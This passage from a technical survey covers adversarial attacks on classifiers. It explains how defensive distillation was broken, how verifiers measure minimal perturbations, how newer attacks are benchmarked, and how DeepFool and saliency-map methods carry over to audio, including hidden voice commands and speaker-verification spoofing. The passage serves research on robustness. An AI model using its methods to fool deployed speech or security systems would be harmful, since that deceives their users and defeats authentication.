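The reason was that the second network learns logits about $T$ times larger than usual during training, to compensate for the division. Without the division, they are so large that they cause numerical problems in the softmax. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments at $T = 100$, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

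Suppose an ordinary network's largest logit exceeds another class's logit by 5. The other class's probability is then roughly $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. If all the logits are 100 times larger, the difference is 500 and the probability is about $10^{-217}$. A 32-bit number can't represent a value that small, so the computer stores 0. The derivative of this probability is proportional to the probability itself, so it also becomes 0, and an attack that follows the derivative has no direction to move in.

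But multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't move the decision boundary, because tied logits stay tied. The defence hid the gradient without moving the adversarial examples. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) classes it as gradient masking.

Small repairs often make the attacks work again. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reduced the logits before the softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of the MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The penalised optimisation of Szegedy and colleagues also works again if its loss uses logits.

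Carlini and Wagner list DeepFool among the attacks that failed, but their explanation concerns the gradients of the probabilities and wouldn't apply if DeepFool uses logits. A factor of 100 would then multiply both the logit gap and its gradient, and cancel when DeepFool divides the gap by the gradient. Vanishing gradients also don't explain every failure, because the fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$, and they could not say why.

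Their own three attacks succeeded on every image. With random targets, the average l2 distance rose from 1.76 on undistilled networks to 2.2 on distilled ones for MNIST, and from 0.33 to 0.60 for CIFAR-10. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That fits MNIST, where the distance did not correlate with the temperature, but the increase of about 80% on CIFAR-10 suggests that distillation moved the boundary somewhat. It still gave far less protection than the earlier success rates had implied.

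Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with a larger $\kappa$, which makes the target's logit exceed the others by a wide margin, and tested the resulting images on the distilled network. At $\kappa = 40$, all of the images transferred.

### Provably minimal perturbations

A stronger attack can show that DeepFool's perturbations are longer than necessary, but its own perturbations may not be minimal either. Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured how far the Carlini and Wagner attack was from the minimum in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this the first serious calculation of a classifier's exact robustness.

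They used Reluplex, a verifier for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it is linear on either side of zero. If each unit's side is fixed, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can check whether some image within distance $\delta$ gets the target label. Reluplex works through the possible cases, considering a unit's two sides separately only when necessary. It either returns an adversarial example or proves that none exists within that distance.

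To find the minimum, Carlini and colleagues ran a binary search, starting from the distance found by the Carlini and Wagner attack. Each Reluplex result either lowered the upper bound or raised the lower one, until the bounds were within 0.001 of each other.

The network had fewer than 100 hidden units and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. The researchers attacked ten digits, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for every digit and measuring distortion in two norms. They repeated the attacks on a copy of the network adversarially trained with projected gradient descent. Reluplex often timed out, so the averages below cover only the cases it finished.

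| Network and norm | Finished | Attack's distance | True minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

On average, the attack came close to the minimum, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. In those cases, the attack had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the true solution, gradient descent reached that solution. Starting from random nearby points didn't help much, which limits what an attacker can gain by trying again.

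The 11.6% figure may not hold for the cases that Reluplex could not finish. For the ordinary network in l-infinity, the attack's average distance was 0.063 over all 90 cases but 0.042 over the ones Reluplex finished, so Reluplex had mostly solved cases close to the boundary. Carlini and colleagues also didn't test DeepFool or the saliency-map attack. Their result can't be combined with the earlier l2 comparisons because those used different networks and a different norm.

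Exact distances can also show that a defence works. In the 35 l-infinity cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. No future attack can find smaller distances for those images and that network. However, the adversarially trained network had the smaller distance in 7 of the 35 cases.

Verifiers remain slow because the problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex can need a few hours for a single input to a network with 300 hidden units. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) solved the same kind of problem 100 to 1,000 times faster on MNIST. It also found that the lower bounds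 from faster, incomplete verifiers were well below the true minimum distance, and that the gap grew with the depth of the network. The bounds from these faster verifiers therefore can't show that an attack is nearly optimal either.

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, but still demonstrates it on handwritten digits. It finds an adversarial example inside the network and then converts it back to an image, so the result isn't directly a minimal change to the pixels.

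### What later attacks repair

The Carlini and Wagner attack spends much of its running time searching for $c$. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which Rony and colleagues published in 2019, doesn't use this constant. At each step, DDN fixes the perturbation's l2 length and uses the gradient only to choose its direction. It shortens the length by a few per cent if the image already has a wrong label, and lengthens it by a few per cent if not. The perturbation therefore moves back and forth across the decision boundary while its direction improves, and DDN keeps the shortest successful perturbation.

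The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of 2021 extends this idea to the l0, l1 and l-infinity norms. It sets the permitted perturbation size with DeepFool's linear distance estimate until the model mislabels the input, then adjusts the size by ever smaller percentages. It shortens its gradient steps throughout.

DeepFool chooses each step without accounting for the distance from the original image. Two other attacks keep its linear approximation but address this problem. One of them, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) by Croce and Hein, projects the image onto the approximate boundary while respecting the limits on pixel values, and favours points close to the original. After crossing the boundary, it moves part of the way back towards the original and repeats the process.

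Going back helps in the ellipse example, where DeepFool moved 2.83 from $(4, 2)$ to $(2, 0)$, although the minimal distance was 2.69. Going a tenth of the way back leads to $(2.2, 0.2)$. DeepFool's steps from there end at about $(1.98, 0.12)$, which is 2.75 from $(4, 2)$, and further rounds bring the distance closer to 2.69.

SuperDeepFool, by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, corrects DeepFool's perturbations when they don't meet the boundary at a right angle. It computes the boundary's normal at DeepFool's end point, keeps only the component of the perturbation along that normal, and runs DeepFool's steps again from the resulting image. Repeating this aligns the perturbation more closely with the normal.

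SparseFool (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) changes few pixels without the saliency-map attack's slow search over pairs. It uses DeepFool to find a boundary point and treats the boundary there as flat. It then changes the pixel with the largest absolute weight in the normal, moving on to the next pixel only if the first reaches its limit. In the four-pixel example, the normal is $(2, 1, -4, 2)$, so SparseFool would brighten the third pixel by 0.225 and leave the others alone. This minimises the l1 norm rather than the number of changed pixels, but it tends to keep that number small.

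Sigma-zero (2024) works on the number of changed entries more directly. That number has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with a smooth approximation:

$$\sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{r_i^2 + \sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The optimiser can reduce this sum gradually, and the attack resets very small changes to zero during the optimisation. Unlike the saliency-map attack, this attack can undo a change that is no longer needed.

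### Where DeepFool and the saliency-map attack rank now

Each new attack's designers usually report that it beats the previous ones, but these comparisons use different networks, code and computing budgets. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 implementations under the same conditions, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the outputs, and backward passes, which compute a gradient.

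The benchmark takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image as the best known result. It then plots each attack's curve of accuracy against perturbation size and scores the attack by

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, $\epsilon_0$ is the perturbation size at which the best known results reduce the accuracy to zero, and $A$ and $A_*$ are the areas under the attack's curve and the best known curve up to $\epsilon_0$. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known result on every image.

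If the best known distances for two images are 1 and 2, an attack scores 80% when its perturbations are 20% too long on both images and 50% when they are 50% too long. When they are twice as long as the best known, it scores 0, whereas a ratio of lengths would give 50%.

The next table gives l2 scores on CIFAR-10 for one implementation of each attack. The undefended network is a Wide ResNet. The masked network uses a defence that obscures its gradients. The average covers five networks, three of which have other defences. The last column gives the average number of forward and backward passes per image on the undefended network.

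| Attack | Undefended | Masked gradients | Average of five | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, original code | 67.2% | 1.2% | 40.7% | 4 + 24 |
| One gradient step | 45.5% | 38.6% | 38.2% | 40 + 20 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.0% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 999 + 999 |
| DDN | 98.0% | 83.2% | 92.9% | 1,000 + 1,000 |
| FAB | 96.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% | 361 + 1,620 |
| FMN | 97.5% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 1,000 + 1,000 |

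DeepFool is among the five lowest-ranked attacks in l2, but on the undefended network it reached two thirds of the best possible score with 28 passes, about one seventieth as many as DDN used. More passes would not help it much, because DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes.

DeepFool did poorly mainly on defended networks. On one adversarially trained network it scored 27.1%, compared with 97.9% for DDN. On the network with masked gradients, DeepFool and FAB both scored about 1%, although they found adversarial examples for more than 90% of the images. Both use the local gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, and on this network that estimate was useless. DDN uses only the gradient's direction and checks the label after each step, which may be why it did much better.

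In AttackBench's l-infinity tests, DeepFool averaged 46.8%, below the fast gradient sign method's 62.9%. The original DeepFool experiments had found the opposite, but they used a single $\epsilon$ for all images, whereas AttackBench searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ that worked on each one.

An attack's score also depends on how it is implemented. Another software library's version of DeepFool used all 2,000 passes on the undefended network and scored only 47.9%.

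AttackBench lists the saliency-map attack and SparseFool but reports no scores for them, and it doesn't include SuperDeepFool. The best evidence of how the saliency-map attack compares with others is still the three- to fourfold gap that Carlini and Wagner measured and its rank of about 30th among the 192 attacks that Sheatsley and colleagues assembled.

Attacks that minimize l0 distance have improved a great deal since the saliency-map attack. Sigma-zero has the highest l0 scores in AttackBench, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. FMN is second on CIFAR-10 with 85.3%. VFGA scored 80.2% on CIFAR-10 with only 18 backward passes, but it found adversarial examples for only 64% of the ImageNet images.

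Even a score near 100% is relative to the other attacks in the benchmark, and a new attack could lower the best known distances. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that no single attack is enough, because different attacks do best on different images. It builds sets of minimum-norm attacks by repeatedly adding the attack or extra passes that most improve the combined result for the computation they add. With 4,000 passes, its l2 set did at least as well as AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566 passes, on 12 of 13 defended networks.

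Distances are worth measuring because, in the same paper, moving AutoAttack's budget away from the usual value changed the ranking of nearly every defence tested. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places under the l2 norm.

### A cheap estimate or evidence of robustness?

Researchers still use DeepFool, often for tasks where the perturbation must be small but need not be the smallest possible. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses it to push data points towards the decision boundary and so distort a measure of how strongly a model has memorised them. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) adapts it to signals in a car's internal network, looking for small changes that get false data past a detector. Gradients in that kind of model can become extremely large, so the adapted attack limits them and takes smaller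 steps.

Other work uses DeepFool to judge how robust a model is. *QShield* (2026) describes it as a valuable tool for measuring a classifier's minimum vulnerability. This use is defensible for ordinary, undefended networks, because DeepFool's distance is exact for linear classifiers, takes a few dozen passes to compute, and needs no tuning. A researcher who wants a rough distance for a million images can't easily run 2,000 passes on each.

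The distance DeepFool finds is poor evidence that a defence works, though, because DeepFool can only overestimate the true distance to the boundary. Its errors also vary greatly between models, as its scores of 67% and 1% show. A network with masked gradients could therefore appear far more robust than an ordinary one even if its boundary were no farther away.

DeepFool can still overestimate robustness when it is turned into a fixed-budget attack. *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) shrinks DeepFool's perturbation to the budget whenever it is too long. The shrunken perturbation will usually stop short of the decision boundary, so the model passes the test on images where DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary exceeds the budget, even if the true distance is within it.

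A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. *INSIGHT* (2025) presents a system that explains visible faults in AI-generated images. The paper reports that the system's explanations stayed coherent under DeepFool, while a competing model, InternVL2, often changed its predictions after almost imperceptible changes. The changed predictions are direct evidence that InternVL2 is fragile, but the coherent explanations are much weaker evidence that INSIGHT is robust, because a stronger attack might still disrupt them.

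## What changes when the input is sound instead of an image?

A digital recording, like an image, is a list of numbers, so an attacker can compute gradients with respect to it and add a small perturbation. Audio models differ from image classifiers mainly in the features they compute as input to the network and, for speech recognisers, in their output. These differences determine which parts of an image attack can be reused on audio.

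### Waveforms, spectrograms and cepstral features

A waveform records air pressure at regular intervals, often 16,000 times a second for speech. A 16-bit file stores each sample as a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767, a much finer scale than the 256 levels of an ordinary image. Rounding therefore matters much less for sound than it did for DeepFool's image perturbations. If a recording peaks at 10,000, a perturbation with 2.5% of its amplitude is 250 steps high.

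Many audio models don't take the waveform as input. They first convert it into a spectrogram, a two-dimensional array that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. The usual method is the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and splits each one into frequencies. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020), in *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness*, write the result as

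$$\text{Sp}(m,\omega) = \left|\sum_n a[n]\,w[n-m]\,e^{-j\omega n}\right|^2,$$

where $a$ is the waveform, $w$ the window, $m$ its position and $\omega$ the frequency. Squaring the magnitude discards the phase, which describes how the waves at different frequencies line up in time.

Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) compress each window further. The computation adds up the energy in a few dozen bands spaced roughly as people perceive pitch, takes logarithms, applies a discrete cosine transform and usually keeps only the first coefficients. *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, and keeps 24 coefficients from each. At 16,000 samples a second, that is 24 numbers for every 160 new samples. A log-Mel spectrogram omits the cosine transform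 and keeps the logarithm of the energy in every band. Wavelet spectrograms replace the Fourier transform with short wave-like functions of different widths.

A network designed for images can take any of these arrays as input, and DeepFool or the saliency-map attack can then change the array's entries as if they were pixels. But the arrays are only partly like images. Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras point out in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models* (2024) that most entries in a spectrogram are close to zero, and that a single sound is spread over separate parts of the array, whereas an object in a photograph usually occupies one region.

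### Why a transcript has no single boundary

An environmental-sound classifier has a fixed list of classes, such as "siren" and "dog bark", so DeepFool can compare the distances to their boundaries as it does for images. A speech recogniser, by contrast, outputs text of any length. DeepSpeech, the recogniser in several of the attacks below, divides the recording into frames and assigns a probability to every character and to a blank in each frame.

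Choosing one symbol per frame gives a path. To turn a path into text, the recogniser merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "aa", "a–" and "–a" all become "a". Many paths lead to the same text, and the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss adds up their probabilities:

$$L_{\text{CTC}}(x,t) = -\log \sum_{\pi \to t}\; \prod_i p_i(\pi_i).$$

The sum runs over every path $\pi$ that becomes the text $t$, and $p_i(\pi_i)$ is the probability of the path's symbol in frame $i$. Suppose there are only two frames, and "a" has probability 0.6 in the first and 0.3 in the second, with the rest going to the blank. The three paths for "a" have probabilities of 0.18, 0.42 and 0.12, which total 0.72, so the loss is 0.33. CTC can train a recogniser without anyone marking where each letter occurs in the recording.

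The example also shows the problem with DeepFool. If the recogniser takes the most likely symbol in each frame, the path is "a–" and the text is "a". Pushing the second frame across its boundary gives "aa", which is still read as "a", while pushing the first frame across its boundary gives two blanks and deletes the letter. Each frame has its own boundaries, and crossing one may not change the text. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) give this as the reason they could not apply DeepFool directly.

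An attacker can't treat every possible text as a rival class either. With 28 characters, a blank and 50 frames, there are $29^{50}$ paths, or about $10^{73}$, and DeepFool needs a gradient for each rival it compares. The smallest perturbation that changes the text would probably change very little of it. Turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" is one edit in 13 characters, which is of little use to an attacker, as Neekhara and colleagues note. Speech attacks therefore aim at a particular phrase or require a large share of the characters to change.

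### How loud is a perturbation?

Audio researchers usually report the size of a perturbation in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 20 dB multiplies the amplitude by ten. Neekhara and colleagues use relative loudness, which compares the perturbation's peak with the recording's:

$$\text{dB}(v) = \max_i\, 20\log_{10}|v_i|, \qquad \text{dB}_x(v) = \text{dB}(v) - \text{dB}(x).$$

This is the ratio of the perturbation's l-infinity norm to the recording's, on a logarithmic scale. A perturbation at −32 dB has a peak of $10^{-32/20} = 0.025$, or 2.5% of the recording's peak. The universal image perturbations were capped at 10, which is 4%, or −28 dB, for an image whose largest value is 250. A perturbation with a very low decibel figure can therefore be close in relative size to one that people could probably see in a photograph.

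The signal-to-noise ratio compares total energies instead of peaks, so it corresponds to the l2 norm:

$$\text{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|v\|_2}.$$

A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. The two measures can give very different results. For example, one second of speech might have a peak of 10,000 and a typical amplitude (the root mean square of its samples) of 2,000, and two different perturbations of it might both have a peak of 250.

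| Perturbation | Relative loudness | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Every sample changes by 250 | −32 dB | 18 dB |
| One sample out of 16,000 changes by 250 | −32 dB | 60 dB |

The first perturbation is a continuous noise and the second is a single click, but they have the same relative loudness. Both measures also describe the recording as a whole, so they don't account for pauses in speech. If the background between two words has a typical amplitude of 50, the continuous noise is five times as strong, or 14 dB louder. A listener may notice it in the pause even if the words drown it out everywhere else.

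Neither measure depends on the volume at which someone plays the recording. Sound pressure level does, because it compares the pressure $p$ in the air with a fixed reference of 20 micropascals, close to the quietest sound that people can hear:

$$\text{SPL} = 20\log_{10}\frac{p}{20\ \mu\text{Pa}}.$$

Conversation is typically about 60 dB on this scale and a quiet room about 30 dB. Turning up the volume by 20 dB raises the speech and the perturbation equally. Their ratio stays the same, but the perturbation can rise from below the threshold of hearing to above it.

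Neekhara and colleagues describe −32 dB as roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. People can hear that noise once the talking stops, so −32 dB doesn't imply silence.

Whether a perturbation is audible also depends on its frequency. A loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in frequency and time, an effect called psychoacoustic masking. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard details listeners wouldn't miss. Suppose the speech at some moment hides sounds below 40 dB near one frequency but only those below 15 dB near another. A 30 dB perturbation is then inaudible at the first frequency but 15 dB above the masking threshold at the second. No single peak or energy ratio can capture this, because the threshold changes with the recording.

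### Do low decibel figures mean inaudible changes?

In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (2020), Vadillo and Santana asked 18 people to judge attacked recordings and analysed how the conventional distortion measures behave. They concluded that these measures do not reliably show whether people notice a perturbation. Eighteen listeners are too few to set a precise threshold of audibility, but the result agrees with the arithmetic above, in which a click and a continuous noise get the same figure. It also matches Sen and colleagues' finding that the pattern of a change to a photograph mattered as well as its size.

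Many audio studies assume that their perturbations are inaudible without running a listening test. Li and colleagues write that the limit on the norm guarantees a perturbation too subtle for people to perceive, but they apply the limit to cepstral coefficients, which people don't hear directly. Esmaeilpour and colleagues describe their attacked spectrograms as visually very similar to the originals, but the audio from two similar-looking spectrograms can still sound different.

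### Attacks made for one recording at a time

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) was the first widely known attack on speech recognisers, and it did not grow out of the image work. It tried to make sounds that a phone would recognise as commands but its owner would not understand. According to Neekhara and colleagues, the attack works backwards from acoustic features to a waveform, and the resulting audio can fool a recogniser when played over the air. The attack relies on MFCCs discarding information, which allows a command and a burst of noise to have similar coefficients even though they sound very different.

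This reverses the usual aim of an adversarial example. The sound does not have to resemble a harmless recording, so there is no norm to minimise. Listeners can clearly hear the noise, though they may not recognise it as speech. Neekhara and colleagues say that the attack was designed for older recognisers, which combined MFCCs with statistical models of speech sounds, and is impractical for studying recognisers that consist entirely of neural networks.

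Carlini and Wagner (2018) brought the image approach to speech in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. Their attack takes any recording $x$ and any phrase $t$, and solves

$$\min_v \; \|v\|_2^2 + c\,L_{\text{CTC}}(x+v,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dB}_x(v) \leq \tau.$$

The penalty has the same form as in their l2 image attack, but uses the CTC loss instead of the difference between two logits. The attack backpropagates through the network and the MFCC computation to the waveform, so the result is always playable audio. Once the recogniser outputs the phrase, the attack lowers the limit $\tau$ and continues, much as their l-infinity image attack lowered its threshold.

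The attack succeeded on every pair of recording and phrase tested on DeepSpeech. The perturbations had an average relative loudness of −31 dB, or 2.8% of the recording's peak, but 95% of them fell between −45 and −15 dB, and −15 dB is about 18% of the peak. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) describe the altered audio as over 99% similar to the original. Neekhara and colleagues call it "quasi-perceptible", which is more useful because a similarity percentage doesn't measure what a listener hears.

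Carlini and Wagner then reduced the average distortion to −38 dB by using a loss closer to the one in their image attack. Minimising the CTC loss keeps altering the audio to make characters more likely even when the recogniser already outputs them as intended. They therefore fixed the path that their first attack had found and, in each frame, penalised only the amount by which the desired symbol's logit fell below the highest other logit. This treats the recording as a series of ordinary classifications, one per frame. The attack works reliably only on a recogniser that takes the most likely symbol in each frame. Many recognisers instead search over several candidate texts, and on those the attack often produced a phrase with errors.

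Two later attacks replaced the single loudness limit with a model of masking. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser whose network assigns each frame to part of a speech sound. The attack first determines which frames should carry which sounds of the target phrase, then uses gradients to push each frame towards its new label, as a targeted image attack would. Hearing thresholds like those used in MP3 compression limit the change at each frequency and moment.

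Up to 98% of these attacks succeeded, and attacking a ten-second recording took less than two minutes. In listening tests, nobody heard the hidden phrases, and people understood the original speech as well as before. Like the digit-naming study of the saliency-map attack, these tests don't show that the changes were imperceptible, because someone can recognise every word and still hear noise behind it.

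Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, split the task into two stages. The first finds a perturbation that produces the chosen sentence, with a limit on its largest sample. The second adds the penalty

$$\sum_k \max\left(p_v(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\right),$$

where $p_v(k)$ is the perturbation's level at frequency $k$ and $\theta_x(k)$ is the level that the recording masks there, both in decibels. In the example with thresholds of 40 and 15 dB, the 30 dB perturbation costs nothing at the first frequency and 15 at the second. The penalty closely resembles the one in Carlini and Wagner's l-infinity image attack, except that the threshold varies with frequency and time instead of being the same for every pixel.

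The attack produced the target sentence every time on Lingvo, a recogniser that generates text one piece at a time and doesn't use CTC. A study with human listeners supported the claim that the changes were effectively imperceptible. Qin and colleagues also made perturbations that still worked with simulated room echoes, a step towards playing them through a loudspeaker, though the simulation doesn't test actual playback.

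Researchers have also used masking to attack speaker recognition systems, which identify voices rather than words. Wu and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues used it to make quieter perturbations that caused a recogniser to identify a piece of speech or music as any speaker they chose.

These attacks use Carlini and Wagner's form of the penalised optimisation of Szegedy and colleagues, with a different loss and measure of distortion. None of them uses DeepFool's projection or the saliency map. They need a long computation for every recording, so an attacker can't use them on live speech. This was the main argument for universal audio perturbations.

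### DeepFool and the saliency map on environmental sounds

The attacks transfer more directly to classifiers with fixed classes. Esmaeilpour and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a network designed for images, after training it on spectrograms of everyday sounds. One data set, UrbanSound8K, has 8,732 recordings of up to four seconds in ten classes, such as sirens, drilling and children playing. Another, ESC-50, has 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes. They trained separate networks on MFCCs, STFT spectrograms and wavelet spectrograms, resizing each array to 128 by 128 entries.

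The experiments used a targeted version of DeepFool and averaged its results over the available labels. The saliency-map attack used a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the most accurate version of each network and a score, up to 1, for how well each attack fooled it. The number in brackets is how many gradient computations the attack needed per batch of recordings.

| Data and features | Accuracy | DeepFool | Saliency-map attack |
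|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K, MFCC | 71.3% | 0.990 (326) | 0.962 (398) |
| UrbanSound8K, STFT | 92.2% | 0.976 (643) | 0.962 (655) |
| UrbanSound8K, wavelet | 94.7% | 0.928 (761) | 0.921 (691) |
| ESC-50, MFCC | 70.2% | 0.991 (248) | 0.951 (251) |
| ESC-50, STFT | 84.5% | 0.951 (331) | 0.970 (361) |
| ESC-50, wavelet | 86.0% | 0.926 (409) | 0.917 (561) |

Both attacks work almost as well on spectrograms as on photographs. Esmaeilpour and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are easier to fool. That often holds when they vary the settings for one kind of feature, but the table shows the opposite when different kinds of feature are compared. The wavelet networks were the most accurate on both data sets, yet they had the lowest scores for both attacks and took the most gradient computations to fool.

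The scores also combine results from different budgets and omit the average distance to the decision boundary, which DeepFool was designed to measure, so they can't show which network is more robust in the sense that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues intended. A later version of the study, *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2022), treats any score above 0.9 as a sign of reasonably high vulnerability, and every entry in the table is above that threshold.

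The perturbations also transferred between networks. Averaged over all six attacks in the study, the transfer ratio between ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and AlexNet ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 for MFCCs and from 0.51 to 0.77 for wavelet spectrograms. An attacker with a similar network and the same kind of features could therefore expect to fool an unknown classifier about half the time or more.

Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, report perturbation sizes, though only as averages over six attacks that include DeepFool and the saliency-map attack. They trained six image networks on spectrograms altered by the fast gradient sign method. When perturbations were limited to an l2 norm of 3, the average attack score was between 0.49 and 0.59, depending on the network and features. Without the limit, the attacks again scored above 0.9 on every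 network, but they needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before this training. Adversarial training thus moved the decision boundaries further from the inputs, as it does for images, but it also reduced accuracy on unaltered sounds by between 7% and 29%.

### Speech emotion

Facchinetti and colleagues tested whether the attacks also work on a network that combines convolutions with long short-term memory (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step. The network assigned each three-second clip of acted speech to one of five emotions. They trained it separately on German, Italian and English recordings, represented as log-Mel spectrograms with 128 frequency bands and 261 time steps.

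The saliency-map attack was the strongest of the seven attacks tested and reduced accuracy to about 1–2% in all three languages. DeepFool reduced it to about 6.5% in German, 8% in Italian and 5.6% in English, and Carlini and Wagner's attack gave similar results. Random guessing among the five emotions would be right 20% of the time.

Some of the remaining accuracy under DeepFool may come from clips that the network misclassified before the attack and assigned to the correct emotion after it.

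More surprisingly, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack and the repeated version of the fast gradient sign method were about equally effective, but their average perturbations differed in size by an order of magnitude. DeepFool's were the largest and Carlini and Wagner's the smallest. On images, DeepFool's perturbations had been at most about five times as large as Carlini and Wagner's. LSTM layers are strongly nonlinear, which could make DeepFool's linear approximation less accurate. However, the comparison used the settings that gave the lowest accuracy, which did not always give the smallest perturbations.

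The language made little difference. Average accuracy under the five white-box attacks was 6.3% for German, 6.7% for English and 6.8% for Italian. Facchinetti and colleagues report that male voices were more vulnerable in 9 of 15 comparisons, but that is close to half and could easily be chance.

### The saliency map with only one output

Speaker verification needs a larger change to the saliency-map attack. A verification system computes a similarity score $S$ between a new recording and one that the account holder made earlier. If the score is above a threshold, the system accepts the speaker. An attacker may want to raise the score for an impostor or lower it for the account holder.

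The original saliency map multiplies a pixel's effect on the target class by its total effect on the other classes. A verification system has no classes to compare, only the score, so the Jacobian shrinks to a single row. Li and colleagues therefore rank the features by the absolute value of the gradient:

$$M_i = \Gamma_i \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The mask $\Gamma_i$ starts at 1 and becomes 0 once feature $i$ has changed by the maximum amount $\epsilon$. At each step, the attack changes the feature with the largest $M_i$ by half of $\epsilon$, in whichever direction helps the attack, and then recomputes the gradient.

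Suppose an impostor wants a higher score, $\epsilon$ is 2, and the gradient for three features is $(0.2, -0.9, 0.5)$. The attack first lowers the second feature by 1. If that feature still has the largest gradient in magnitude, the attack lowers it by another 1, which brings it to the limit, and removes it from the search. It then raises the third feature by 1 if the gradients are still in the same order.

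The audio version drops much of the 2015 attack. It no longer changes features in pairs, which let a second feature compensate for the first one's unwanted effect on other classes. It also has no stopping rule. It always takes 300 steps and can't change any feature by more than $\epsilon$, so it works within a fixed budget instead of looking for the smallest number of changes. The changes are still sparse, because a four-second recording with 24 coefficients every 10 milliseconds has 9,600 features, of which 300 steps can change at most 3%. The ranking is simpler but similar to the original's, because the probability version of the 2015 attack ranks eligible pixels by the square of a single derivative, which gives the same order as the absolute value.

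Li and colleagues tested the attack on VoxCeleb1, a collection of short speech clips, against an x-vector system, which turns each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects real speakers. For comparison, the table includes the repeated fast gradient sign method, which changes every feature.

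| Attack | Largest change to a feature | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.97% |
| Saliency-map | 1 | 20.41% |
| Saliency-map | 3 | 48.28% |
| Saliency-map | 5 | 60.22% |
| Repeated gradient sign | 0.3 | 39.87% |
| Repeated gradient sign | 1 | 95.02% |
| Repeated gradient sign | 2 | 99.96% |

An error rate above 50% means that impostors tend to score higher than the real speakers. The saliency-map attack needs much larger changes to push the error rate that high, which is expected because it alters only a small share of the features.

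Wu and colleagues used the same algorithm with a limit of 2. This raised the equal error rate from 5.93% to 56.04% on an x-vector system and from 8.39% to 79.41% on an r-vector system, which uses a ResNet. The x-vector result is hard to reconcile with the table, where a similar system reached only 48.28% with a larger limit of 3. The two studies share an author and used the same number of steps and the same step rule, so the difference presumably comes from the systems or the test recordings. One study's result at a single limit is evidently not a precise measure of the attack's strength.

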